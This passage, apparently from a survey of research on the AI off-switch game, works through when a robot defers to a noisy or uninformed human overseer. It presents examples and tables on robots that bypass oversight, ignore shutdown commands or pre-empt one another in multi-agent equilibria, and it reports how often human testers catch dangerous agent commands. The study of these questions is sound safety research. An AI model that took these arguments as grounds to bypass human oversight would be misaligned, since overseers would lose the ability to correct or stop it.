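A logistic distribution has more of its probability near zero than a Gaussian with the same standard deviation. The logistic human therefore makes fewer errors at the moderate stakes that dominate this example, so the robot can defer to a slightly noisier human. At large stakes the Gaussian human is more reliable, because extreme noise is rarer under a Gaussian. The robot's decision depends little on which of the two curves describes the human, and far more on whether errors become rarer as the stakes rise, as the constant-rate human shows.

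### A human who cannot tell close options apart

The same paper describes a human with a limit of discernment, here called d. She chooses correctly whenever the action is better or worse than shutdown by more than d. If the difference is smaller, she can't tell which option is better.

Suppose she tosses a coin in those cases. In the running example, the robot then defers as long as d is below about 2.4. At that limit she is wrong in 36% of all decisions, more often than the logistic human. The robot still has no reason to bypass her, because her errors all involve stakes below 2.4 and lower the payoff by only 1.10 on average.

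In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, the human picks both options when they are nearly equal in value to her, instead of tossing a coin. Deferring then has two possible values, one for each way of resolving these cases, and the paper subtracts a small penalty from both for her imprecision. It gives two rules for comparing this pair of values with a single number.

- Under the cautious rule, the robot defers only if the lower value is at least as good as its fallback. Leaving out the penalty, the robot in the running example does so when d is below about 2.0. The lower value assumes that she switches the robot off in every close call.
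- Under the permissive rule, it is enough for the higher value to be as good as the fallback. The higher value assumes that she allows every action she can't judge, so she stops only clearly harmful ones. Without the penalty this robot defers at any d.

A robot certain of U behaves differently with this human than with a logistic one. If |U| is at most d, the penalty makes deferring worse than the fallback. If |U| is greater than d, she is sure to choose correctly, so the robot loses nothing by deferring. The paper concludes that a robot must be uncertain to leave its switch working when the human is not fully rational, but its own proposition allows an exception when |U| is greater than d.

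Benavoli and colleagues note in the follow-up that a person can also look unreliable when she has made no mistake. Their example is a retailer's refund desk, where each outcome has a cash value and either complies with the returns policy or doesn't. An employee may have no settled way of trading one against the other, so if she is forced to choose, she may pick one option today and the other next week. They prove that a robot which assumes complete preferences, meaning that she can always rank two options, will model her as boundedly rational. In the off-switch game it would attribute her reversals to noise, estimate a high β, and become less willing to defer. They propose dropping the assumption of completeness. There is then no single U for her to get wrong, and a threshold on β no longer describes the problem.

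### Beliefs that are not Gaussian

Keep the logistic human and change the robot's belief instead. For a positive mean, the threshold is the β that solves

E[ U / (1 + exp(U/β)) ] = 0

The simplest case is an action worth either +1 or −1, where the robot is 90% confident in +1. The stake is 1 either way, so the robot defers exactly when the human's error rate at that stake is below the robot's own 10%. The human's odds of choosing correctly are exp(1/β), and setting them to 9 gives the threshold β* = 1/ln 9, or about 0.46. The next table compares this belief with some others. Its fourth column applies the Gaussian formula to each belief's mean and variance, and the last column gives the threshold for a human with the same error rate at every stake.

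| Belief about U | Mean | Exact β* | Gaussian formula | Constant error rate q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 22% |
| +1 (90%) or −1 (10%) | 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 10% |
| +1 (95%) or −10 (5%) | 0.45 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 34% |
| Uniform from −40 to 60 | 10 | 43 | 41.7 | 31% |
| Uniform from −10 to 90 | 40 | 6.6 | 10.4 | 1.2% |

For the uniform belief from −40 to 60, the Gaussian formula is about 4% too low. It generally works well when the mean is small compared with the standard deviation. The threshold is then large compared with most of the stakes, so the logistic curve is nearly straight over that range and the result depends almost entirely on the mean and variance.

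The shape of the belief matters more when the robot is more confident. Neth, a critic of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, uses a uniform belief from −10 to 90 for the hotel booking. Its standard deviation is the same as for −40 to 60, but the Gaussian formula overstates its threshold by more than half. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation includes harms well beyond 10, and its expected harm is 1.1, compared with 0.5 for the uniform belief. Under the uniform belief, the human can prevent only small harms, which a logistic human often misses.

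The formula errs in the other direction when U is either +1 or −1, and the error grows with confidence. At 99.9% confidence, the exact threshold is 0.14, but the formula gives 0.002. The exact threshold falls slowly because the odds of a correct choice grow exponentially as β shrinks, so a modest reduction in noise offsets a large increase in the robot's confidence.

The uniform beliefs also show that the robot judges better at some stakes and the human at others. Under the belief from −40 to 60, if the robot is told that the stake is below 40, the action is equally likely to be good or bad, so any human with finite noise is a better judge. If the stake is above 40, the action must be good, and asking her can only do harm. A robot that could learn the stake first would ask her when it was below 40 and act without asking when it was above.

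### Rare, large harms

A robot that is 95% sure its action is worth +1, and otherwise expects −1, has a noise threshold of 0.34. If the unlikely outcome is −10 instead, the threshold rises sixteenfold to 5.4. A human with that much noise wrongly stops 45% of the good actions, which loses 0.43 on average, but she also stops 86% of the disasters, which avoids an average loss of 0.43. The robot is right to ask her even though it is 95% sure its action is good and she decides ordinary cases almost at random.

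The table keeps the 5% probability and changes only the size of the harm.

| Size of the harm | Mean | Fallback | β* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Act | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.7 | Act | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.45 | Act | 5.4 |
| 19 | 0 | Act or shut down | None: defers at any finite noise |
| 20 | −0.05 | Shut down | 209 |
| 100 | −4.05 | Shut down | 45 |

As the possible harm increases up to 19, the robot becomes more willing to ask. Above 19, the robot would shut itself down if it didn't defer, so the benefit of asking comes from the 95% of cases in which the action is useful. The threshold stays high because a logistic human seldom allows a very harmful action. The symmetry that Agrawal and colleagues proved means that each row has the same threshold when the signs of its payoffs are reversed. For example, a robot that expects −1 but sees a 5% chance of +10 also has a threshold of 5.4, below which it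 asks instead of shutting itself down.

These high thresholds depend on the robot assigning the disaster enough probability. If the chance of −10 is 1% instead of 5%, the threshold drops from 5.4 to 0.46. If the robot assigns the disaster no probability, it is certain the action is good and won't defer to anyone who might err.

The thresholds also depend on the human recognising a disaster. The logistic rule guarantees that she does, but she may well never have seen a rare disaster before. With a 5% chance of −10, the five-statistic condition requires her to be 1.9 times as likely to stop the disaster as to stop a good action. Someone who stops 60% of disasters and 40% of good actions is only 1.5 times as likely, so the robot does better to act without her.

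## What changes when asking costs, rounds repeat, knowledge differs or robots multiply

So far, asking has been free. Suppose instead that each question costs c, in the same units as U, because it takes up the human's time or delays the work. Deferring is then worth c less, so the robot defers only if its incentive to defer, Δ, is greater than c. In the running example (mean 1, standard deviation 2), Δ is 0.21 when the human's noise β is 1, so a cost of 0.21 lowers the deference threshold for β from 2 to 1.

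| Cost of a question | Deference threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.09 | 1.5 |
| 0.21 | 1 |
| 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.40 or more | None: the robot never asks |

The last row follows because even a flawless human prevents an expected harm of 0.396. If asking a question lowers the expected payoff by more than that, the robot does better not to ask anyone.

When asking has no cost, a robot with a mean of zero defers to anyone better than a coin toss. With a cost, this robot also has a threshold. For σ = 2 and a cost of 0.05, it defers only if β is below about 20.

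When asking is free, the robot's choice to ask depends only on the ratios between μ, σ and β. If all three shrink to a tenth, Δ does too, but the cost of a question may stay the same. A robot that would have gained 0.21 by asking then gains 0.021, and a cost of 0.05 is enough to stop it. So the robot decides without asking when the stakes are small enough, even if the human's noise shrinks in proportion to them.

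### Certainty and the price of a question

A robot that is certain of U has a Δ of exactly zero when the human is rational, so it is indifferent between asking her and deciding for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* states as a corollary that if communication has any positive cost, such a robot never defers, even to a rational human. The paper summarizes this by saying that the robot always disables its off switch, which is right if the robot is certain that the action is good. If it is certain that the action is bad, it shuts itself down without asking.

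A robot that is nearly certain its action is good also has little reason to ask. If its belief about the action's utility has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, it gains only 0.004 by deferring to a rational human, so it will act without asking her if asking costs 0.01.

The paper scales the cost of asking to the utility of the status quo, because utilities learned from comparisons have no absolute scale. In the off-switch game the status quo has utility 0, so the cost of every question would also be 0. Scaling the cost to another quantity, such as σ, avoids this problem.

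The paper advises people who value the off switch not to penalise messages to the robot. This works only up to a point, because answering still takes the human's time even if a designer removes the penalty from the robot's utility function. Suppose a question takes time worth 0.3 to her and her β is 1. A robot that ignores this loss asks in order to gain 0.21, and she ends up 0.09 worse off than if it had acted without asking.

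Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a couch cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be useless. They expect the best robot to take some uncertain actions without asking but still shut off when told to. It isn't clear whether such a robot counts as corrigible, so they suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

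A cost for asking also changes the behaviour of a robot that consults the human and then decides for itself. Without the cost, it loses nothing by asking a very noisy person and ignoring her answer. With the cost, it asks only if her answer could change what it does, so it asks in exactly the same cases as a robot that commits itself to her decision.

### When the game goes on

A robot that shuts down in the original game gives up one action, but in a longer game it also gives up everything it could have done later. Freedman and Gleave study this with a robot that has two actions, a and b, and can also skip a round without switching off. The human can tell the robot to shut off but can't force it to.

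In their example, the game lasts 100 rounds. Action a is worth −1 each time and action b is worth 1, but the robot doesn't know these values. It proposes a, and the human tells it to shut off. If this were the only round, the robot would conclude that a isn't worth doing and obey. With 99 rounds left, it does better to skip the rest of the round and propose b in the next one. If she approves and the robot then does b in every remaining round, they both get 99 instead of 0. Freedman and Gleave conclude that a robot maximising expected utility won't shut off on command as long as it has other actions to propose.

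The human in this example doesn't want the robot off, because she shares its payoff and would also lose the 99. She wants to reject a, but she can only do that by ordering a shutdown. Freedman and Gleave therefore add a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal and leaves the robot on. A rational human will say "wait" if any other action is worth taking. If she says "shut off" instead, the robot can infer that nothing it might propose is worth doing, so it has no reason to stay on.

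This fix depends on her choosing correctly between the two replies. If she sometimes says "shut off" when she should have said "wait", the robot can lose all the remaining rounds by obeying her.

### Judging a whole plan

Freedman and Gleave argue that human error will grow in longer games, because the robot can propose a plan covering many rounds and people find long, branching plans hard to evaluate. They expect a robot that knows this to become more willing to disregard shutdown commands. According to the threshold formula, whether it does depends on how the stakes grow with the plan.

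Take the running belief, and let the human accept or reject a ten-step plan as a whole.

- Suppose the plan repeats one action ten times, and the action has the same unknown value each time. The mean and the standard deviation both grow tenfold, so the threshold rises from 2 to 20. The robot becomes less willing to defer only if her noise grows more than tenfold.
- Suppose the ten actions are different and their values are independent. The mean grows tenfold, but the standard deviation grows only by a factor of √10. The threshold is then 40/(2 × 10), which is still 2, so any growth in her noise brings the robot closer to acting alone.

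The argument is therefore strongest for varied plans, which are presumably also the hardest to judge.

Freedman and Gleave suggest that the human approve only plans under which the robot asks before each small step. She can check by inspection that a plan does this, and she can judge small steps more accurately. Asking step by step would help even if her accuracy did not improve, because she can remove the bad steps and keep the good ones. For the ten independent actions, a flawless human adds 0.15 to the plan's expected value of 10 if she can only accept or reject the whole plan, and 3.96 if she judges each action separately. A noisy human with β = 1 at each step still adds 2.10.

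The drawback is that the number of questions grows in proportion to the length of the game. If each question subtracts 0.21, ten questions use up the whole 2.10.

A reader commenting on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* doubted that people can always judge small steps safely, since someone approving individual bits sent over an internet connection would have no idea what they were for. The reader also thought Freedman and Gleave should have emphasized errors in the robot's model of the human more than her irrationality. On this view, her irrationality is mostly unproblematic if the robot models it exactly and its prior leaves room for her true values.

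The running example supports this as far as average payoffs go. If her β is 4 but the robot thinks she is perfectly rational, it defers, and she loses 0.208 compared with a robot that knew her β and acted alone. The opposite mistake is worse. If she is perfectly rational but the robot thinks her β is 4, it bypasses her and she loses 0.396. But the reader's reply doesn't provide a working off switch, since a robot that correctly takes her β to be 4 bypasses her too. Someone who answered in the same thread agreed that wrong models of people are a severe problem, but favoured robots that stay uncertain between several models of the human, because a perfect model seemed unattainable.

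Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, let both sides learn when oversight is worthwhile. At each step, an AI chooses whether to act or ask, while a human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. They show that if the AI benefits from acting alone more often, this change can't make the human worse off. The result requires the designer to build a particular structure into the two players' rewards, and asking must be a burden for the AI.

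In one of Overman and Bayati's simulations, an agent's trained route crosses patches of lava. The simulated overseer doesn't know where the agent is going and picks a random move that avoids the lava. The agent learned to ask her near the lava and act alone elsewhere, and it reached its goal without any safety violations. It gains by asking only near the lava because her moves keep it safe there but give it little help elsewhere. Overman and Bayati also fine-tuned two 30-billion-parameter language models, one as the AI and one as the human, on tasks that used software tools, and safety violations fell there as well.

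### What the robot knows and she doesn't

In all these games, the human knows what the action is worth, even if she sometimes chooses badly. In practice, a robot may have information that she lacks. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (AAAI 2025), Garber, Subramani and colleagues give each player a private observation and look for the pair of strategies with the highest expected payoff. The robot may do best to act without asking her, even though questions are free, the payoff is shared, and the human makes no random errors.

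In the File Deletion Game, an assistant has written code to delete some files on a woman's computer. She knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
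| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human has to decide from the version number alone. On version 1.0 the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she allows it. The expected payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant can do better by asking only about modern code and running legacy code without asking. The human keeps to the same rule, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The preprint *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (2024) adds that no other pair of strategies does as well.

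### Why ignorance differs from noise

When the assistant always asks, she gets both legacy cases wrong, although she reasons perfectly from what she knows. She stops the code worth +3 and allows the code worth −1. From the worst action to the best, she stops −5, allows −1, stops +3 and allows +5. No value of β produces this pattern, because a logistic human is always more likely to allow a better action than a worse one.

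The assistant also sees the type of code before it decides, which tells it whether she will be right or wrong. It can therefore ask her about modern code, where she is always right, and decide about legacy code without asking. With a noisily rational human, the robot can't predict when she will make a mistake at a given U, so it has to weigh her average reliability over all the values of U it considers possible.

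Higher stakes don't help her either. If every payoff in the table were ten times as large, a logistic human with β = 1 would almost never err, but the woman would make the same mistakes. She needs information, and a question can supply some. Under the best pair of strategies, the assistant asks only about modern code, so when it asks, she knows the code is modern.

Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows. This generalises the result for a rational human in the original game. If the robot knows everything she knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, deference does not increase steadily as she learns more.

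Giving the human better information can make her better off and also make the assistant ask less often. In one variant of the game, the system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. On these three versions, code A is worth 1, −2 and 3, and code B is worth −5, 3 and 3. If the human sees only the first digit, the assistant does best to ask about both types of code. She allows the code on version 2.0 and stops it otherwise, for an average value of 1. If she sees the whole version number, the assistant does best to ask about B and run A without asking. It then asks half as often, and the average rises to 4/3 because the only outcome they avoid is the −5.

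Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or the robot less, can make the robot defer less. By contrast, more choice noise in the one-robot game always lowers Δ, so a less noisy human is never a reason to defer less.

### A message that replaces a question

When the human lacks information that the robot has, the robot can still leave every decision to the human if it has enough possible messages to report everything it has seen. But Garber and colleagues prove that a limited channel can make the robot defer less than it would with no channel at all.

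In one example, the human knows whether her computer is type X, Y or Z, and the robot knows which of three scripts it has. All nine combinations are equally likely.

| Her computer | Script 1 | Script 2 | Script 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | +3 | +5 | −2 |
| Y | +3 | −2 | +5 |
| Z | −1 | −9 | −9 |

Without messages, the robot does best to ask about every script. The human then allows the scripts on X and Y and stops them on Z, for a total of 12 over the nine cases.

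Now the robot can send one of two messages with its question. It does best to use them to tell her whether it has script 2 or script 3. She then allows script 2 only on X and script 3 only on Y, which is worth 10. This leaves no message for script 1. If the robot asked about script 1, either message would make her think it had another script, and she would allow script 1 on only one computer, for 3. Running it without asking is worth 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, so the robot doesn't ask. The total rises to 15, and the robot now bypasses her in a third of all cases. A third message would let it ask every time again, for a total of 16.

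### When she ignores what a question implies

The optimal strategies assume that the human understands why the robot is asking. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, analyzes what happens if she doesn't, using a model that also includes repeated rounds and a penalty for asking.

A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. The robot can sense whether the shelf bracket is sound, but the operator can't see this from the floor. The grasp is worth 430 to her if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is damaged. She thinks there is a 30% chance of damage, so she values the grasp at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot go ahead. Asking her lowers the payoff by 100.

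Suppose the bracket is damaged. If the operator treats a question as routine, she will approve the grasp anyway. The robot would lose 100 by asking, so it doesn't ask, and the stack topples. If they both understand that the robot asks only when it has found damage, she can infer from a question that she should stop the grasp. This understanding is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per round on average, even though the robot assigns a 50% chance that she would never want the grasp stopped.

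Here the robot fails to defer because it expects her to approve something harmful. She makes no random errors, and making the robot less certain about the bracket wouldn't help, since its certainty makes the warning valuable. Tong recommends interfaces that make questions credible, for instance by keeping them rare, because operators learn to ignore a robot that asks before every grasp.

Repeated rounds can correct the misunderstanding. If the bracket is damaged, each round has a 90% chance of a toppled stack or a dropped item. Neither happens with a sound bracket, so she soon learns the truth from the accidents. The robot can also ask in the first round, even though it knows she will approve, because the question changes what she believes in the next round. This is better than never asking if she is likely enough to be someone who would want the grasp stopped. That probability would have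 to exceed 12% if she acted on the question at once. Because she acts one round later, and each round counts 90% as much as the one before, it has to exceed 13%.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) handles private information differently, by changing what the agent values. It proves that a small set of utility functions guarantees corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game, then extends the approach to many steps. One part of the approach tests whether the off switch still works, meaning that an agent that waits and then receives an "off" command would really be off. Such an agent protects the switch because its utility function includes it, whereas the robot in the off-switch game protects the switch only when the human's decision is worth having.

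### Several robots under one human

Agrawal and colleagues, who proved the threshold formula for a single robot, also analyse multiple robots overseen by one noisy human. The robots choose at the same time whether to act, wait for approval or shut down. If there are two robots and both wait, the human decides whether both act, only the first acts, only the second acts, or neither does. She picks each outcome with a probability proportional to exp(value/β).

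Suppose the utilities add, so that if both act the outcome is worth u₁ + u₂. The weights of the four outcomes are then 1, exp(u₁/β), exp(u₂/β) and exp((u₁ + u₂)/β). Their sum factorises:

(1 + exp(u₁/β)) × (1 + exp(u₂/β))

Her choice among four outcomes is therefore the same as two separate logistic choices, one for each robot. Any move by the second robot adds the same amount to each of the first robot's options, so it can't change which of them is best. Each robot keeps its own threshold, which is σ²/(2|μ|) for a Gaussian belief. If each robot would strictly prefer to wait when it is the only robot, then the only equilibrium in pure strategies is for all of them to wait. In an equilibrium, no robot can do better by changing only its own move. Agrawal and colleagues prove this result for any number of robots and any beliefs with finite averages.

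### The two advertising campaigns

The result no longer holds when the utilities don't simply add. The main example adds a second agent, with its own campaign, to the advertising case, and the same marketing manager (β = 1) oversees both. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget and the outcome is worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent is optimistic about its own campaign (its belief has mean 0.48) and pessimistic about the other (mean −0.48), with a standard deviation of 1 for both.

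Each cell below gives the expected payoff by the first agent's beliefs, then by the second's.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 shuts down | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent shuts down, each prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48). But if the second agent waits or acts, the first does better to act. The second would wait if the first waited (0.40 against 0.39), but it does better to act if the first acts. The only pure equilibrium is therefore for both to launch without asking, although by their own estimates both would do better if both waited (0.39 and 0.40 instead of −0.10 and 0.10). Agrawal and colleagues explain that an agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting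 agent expects to do harm, and that acting prevents this.

### The marginal-contribution rule

Suppose the second robot is certain to act. If the first one waits, the human chooses between the second robot's action alone, worth u₂, and both actions together, worth f(u₁, u₂). Only the difference between two options affects a logistic choice, so u₂ can be subtracted from both. She then chooses between 0 and

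z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂

which is what the first robot's action adds, given that the other acts. This is the ordinary off-switch game with z in place of U. The first robot defers exactly when it would defer in that game, which for a Gaussian z means that the size of its mean is at most its variance divided by 2β.

When utilities add, z is u₁ and nothing changes. In the advertising example, the first agent's contribution is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂). The agent believes u₁ − u₂ has mean 0.96 and, if the two values are independent, variance 2. Multiplying by 0.4 gives a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, so its deference threshold is 0.32/0.768, or about 0.42. For the second agent, the factor is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.625. Alone, each agent has a threshold of 1.04, just above the manager's noise of 1.

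The calculation adds to the pre-emption explanation by showing that the budget split lowers the threshold. Replacing u₁ by u₁ − u₂ alone doubles both the mean and the variance, which leaves the threshold at 1.04. But once the other campaign is running, each agent's decision affects only 40% or 60% as much money while the manager's noise stays the same, so her choices become less reliable relative to what is at stake.

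The agents' disagreement conflicts with an assumption of the original game, that U is drawn from the robot's own belief. Two agents whose means for the same campaign are 0.48 and −0.48 can't both be calibrated in that sense.

Two robots that agree about everything can still fail to defer. Suppose both believe that each action has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 1, that β is 1, and that running both actions adds 0.15. Each robot would defer alone, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. But if one robot acts, the other's action contributes 0.55 on average, which is above the limit, so the other acts too. Both robots acting is therefore an equilibrium.

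Agrawal and colleagues call the additive result "knife-edge", and report the same failure with many other ways of combining utilities, including taking the larger or the smaller of the two. The term fits the theorem, which covers all beliefs only if utilities add exactly, but a particular robot can keep deferring even when they are quite far from adding. For example, a robot whose mean is 0.3 instead of 0.4 still defers to the human when the other robot acts, as long as the extra value of running both is no more than 0.2. Robots that were already close to their thresholds are the most likely to stop deferring.

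The failure occurs only if the human is noisy. A human with β above 0 may pick a bad outcome that the robot could have ruled out by acting. If she always picks the best outcome available, waiting only gives her more outcomes to pick from, so a robot never does worse by waiting, whatever the other robots do and however the utilities combine. Agrawal and colleagues show this for robots that know the utilities, and the argument also covers robots that don't, because it works for every possible pair of values.

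With several robots, a robot can defer more to a less reliable human. Dable-Heath and colleagues computed equilibria for two robots that are unsure which of two games they are in. In the first game, each robot has an action that is best whatever the other robot does. The second is like rock-paper-scissors, where each robot's best action depends on what the other robot does. For some beliefs about which game they are in, a robot asks for supervision more often as the human becomes less likely to choose rationally. The robots in such a game may choose at random, with probabilities that keep the other robot indifferent between its options. How often a robot asks then depends partly on the other robot's payoffs, so it can ask more often even when the human's advice gets worse.

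## Estimating whether a robot would defer to a given person

So far we have assumed that the robot knows β, the size of the human's choice noise. For a real person, someone has to estimate β, most obviously from her past decisions to allow or stop actions. Under the logistic rule, the probabilities of those decisions depend only on the ratio U/β, so no amount of choice data can determine U and β separately. The Gaussian noise model in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* has the same property.

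### The threshold in log-odds

The robot can apply the threshold without separating them. Let L = U/β. This is the log-odds that the human approves the action: she approves half the time when L is 0, 73% of the time when L is 1, and 12% of the time when L is −2. If the robot's belief about U is Gaussian, its belief about L is Gaussian too, with mean μ/β and variance σ²/β². Dividing both sides of the threshold condition |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β) by β gives

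Var(L) ≥ 2·|E[L]|

The robot defers when the variance of L exceeds twice the absolute value of its mean. In the running example with β = 1, L has mean 1 and variance 4, so the robot defers. With β = 4, the mean and variance are both 0.25, so the robot acts.

For a belief of any shape, write p for the probability that she approves. Then

Δ/β = E[L·p] − max(E[L], 0)

Choices therefore show whether the incentive to defer is positive, but give its size only in units of β. A designer who knows that asking a question gains 0.21β can't tell whether it is worth a minute of the person's time. The designer could set the scale in dollars by including some choices that involve known amounts of money. For example, if adding $1 to the value of an action raises the log-odds of approval by 0.2, then β is $5.

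### Why one approval rate is not enough

Suppose a robot proposes four kinds of action equally often and can't tell them apart in advance, but its designers can sort them afterwards. The designers have long records for two people, Ana and Ben.

| Kind of action | Ana approves | Log-odds | Ben approves | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2.94 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.39 | 60% | 0.41 |
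| 3 | 50% | 0 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10% | −2.20 | 50% | 0 |
| Average | 59% | 0.53 | 59% | 0.36 |

Ana and Ben both approve 59% of proposals. A robot that works for Ana gains 0.39β by deferring to her, mostly because she stops the fourth kind of action, while a robot that works for Ben loses 0.13β by deferring to him. Ben approves every kind of action at least half the time, which under the logistic rule means he dislikes none of them, so deferring to him doesn't prevent anything he dislikes.

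An overall accuracy rate isn't enough to predict deference either. A robot with the running belief should defer to a logistic human who errs in 25% of decisions overall, but not to someone who errs 25% of the time at every stake. Telling them apart requires error rates at several stakes. Under the logistic rule, plotting the log-odds of a correct choice against the stake gives a straight line through the origin with slope 1/β. For someone with the same error rate at every stake, the line is flat.

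Log-odds alone can't reveal this difference, because they depend on both the stake and the noise. Someone who always errs 25% of the time has log-odds of 1.1 for every good action and −1.1 for every bad one. A robot that assumed a fixed β would conclude that all its actions had equal stakes. Given the running belief's 69% chance that an action is good, it would expect deferring to gain 0.06β, but deferring loses 0.052. The log-odds form of the threshold therefore works only if β is the same for every decision.

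### When the robot is unsure how noisy she is

If the robot is unsure of β, and β is independent of U, it averages Δ over its beliefs about β. Suppose the robot in the running example thinks the human is equally likely to have β = 0 or β = 4. Then

Δ = ½ × 0.396 + ½ × (−0.208) = 0.094

so it defers, although the average noise is 2, exactly at the threshold. The average comes out positive because Δ falls more and more slowly once the noise is large, and never drops below −0.5.

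Uncertainty about β can also weaken the incentive to defer. If β is equally likely to be 0 or 2, Δ is 0.198, slightly less than the 0.210 when β is known to be 1, because while the noise is small, each increase in β lowers Δ by more than the last.

The robot would do better if it knew the person's β. In the first example, it would defer if β were 0 and act if β were 4, raising its average gain from 0.094 to 0.198. It could make a good guess from a few of the person's past decisions that had obvious answers, since someone with β = 4 often gets those wrong.

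The threshold test assumes that a person's β is independent of the stake. A person with a constant 25% error rate violates this assumption, because she behaves like a logistic human whose β is always 0.91 times the stake. Her average β under the running belief is 1.63, well below the threshold, but the robot still loses by deferring to her because her β is highest when the most is at stake.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's comparisons of its outputs, usually with one fixed β for everybody. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes varying β between comparisons, so that training gives less weight to judgements that a bias has probably distorted. A robot deciding whether to defer would similarly have to adjust β for each proposed action, and would need to predict which decisions the person finds hard.

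### Simulated robots that learn from choices

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* contains simulations in which a robot learns what a person wants from her choices and then decides whether to defer. Its authors drew 1,000 utility functions at random. From each one they generated 30 comparisons between pairs of options, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 on the value of each option. The robot saw only the comparisons, and used them to form a belief about the utility function in one of four ways:

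- a single best estimate, with no uncertainty around it;
- Laplace's method, which puts a Gaussian around that best estimate;
- expectation propagation, which fits a Gaussian by matching means and variances;
- sampling from the exact belief, which is somewhat lopsided.

The robot that used a single best estimate never deferred. The other three made similar decisions, and the one that used sampling came closest to the best decisions. A crude measure of uncertainty therefore worked nearly as well as an exact one.

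The single-estimate result needed no simulation, because a robot that is certain of U never defers to a noisy person. The paper labels this version "NN" and equates it with using a neural network. In their follow-up, Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers must abandon "deterministic predictions", meaning single-value predictions such as those of standard neural networks.

That is a fair conclusion about single-value predictions, but it doesn't rule out neural networks. The simulation used the best estimate from the same statistical model in place of a trained network. Networks can also express uncertainty. For example, a designer can train several on the same data and treat the disagreement between their predictions as a rough measure of uncertainty. The argument also concerns robots that choose by maximising expected utility under their estimate. A language model trained to ask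 before deleting files may ask without calculating anything like Δ.

To decide whether to defer, a robot needs to know how much of its uncertainty is about what the person wants and how much comes from noise in her choices. A network that predicts her probability of approval may not separate the two. Suppose it predicts that she will approve an action 60% of the time. If she mildly likes every action of this sort but chooses noisily, the robot should act. If she firmly wants 60% of them and firmly rejects the rest, the robot should ask.

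A person might also try to influence what the robot learns. The signalling-game paper proves that if her choices contain no random noise, she does best to report her preferences honestly, because the robot is working for her. With random noise, she could gain by misleading the robot when she was about to choose wrongly, but she would have to foresee her own mistake. The paper leaves that case for later work.

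### How often people stop a harmful action

Several experiments from 2026 measured how well people supervise AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with software tools. The largest is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask permission before running a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. However, Anthropic was arguing for that check, and the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk.

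A person with a low catch rate can still be worth asking. In the running example, the robot should ask her if she is at least 3.5 times as likely to stop a harmful action as a useful one. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use. Suppose the testers also wrongly stopped 3% of useful commands, and that their catch rate did not depend on the size of the harm. They would then stop harmful commands 4.5 times as often as useful ones, so the robot should ask them. After 50 prompts the ratio would be only 1.7, and the robot should act without asking. This calculation is rough because it combines figures from two groups of people, but it suggests that a robot could stop deferring to a person within one working session.

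Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured both kinds of error in the same people. Eighty volunteers each used one of four interfaces to judge six harmful and six harmless proposals from an agent. Many of the harmful proposals looked innocent on their own. In one scenario, the agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but it has built the file from invoice data that the user told it not to share.

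The last two columns of the table apply the volunteers' error rates to a robot with standard deviation 2, assuming the rates are the same at every stake. If it did not defer, a robot with mean 1 would act and one with mean −1 would shut down.

| Interface | Harmful proposals stopped | Harmless proposals stopped | Δ if μ = 1 | Δ if μ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description only | 45% | 8% | 0.06 | −0.40 |
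| Adds the exact command | 57% | 10% | 0.08 | −0.25 |
| Adds the user's instructions and a full log | 68% | 13% | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 76% | 14% | 0.10 | 0.00 |

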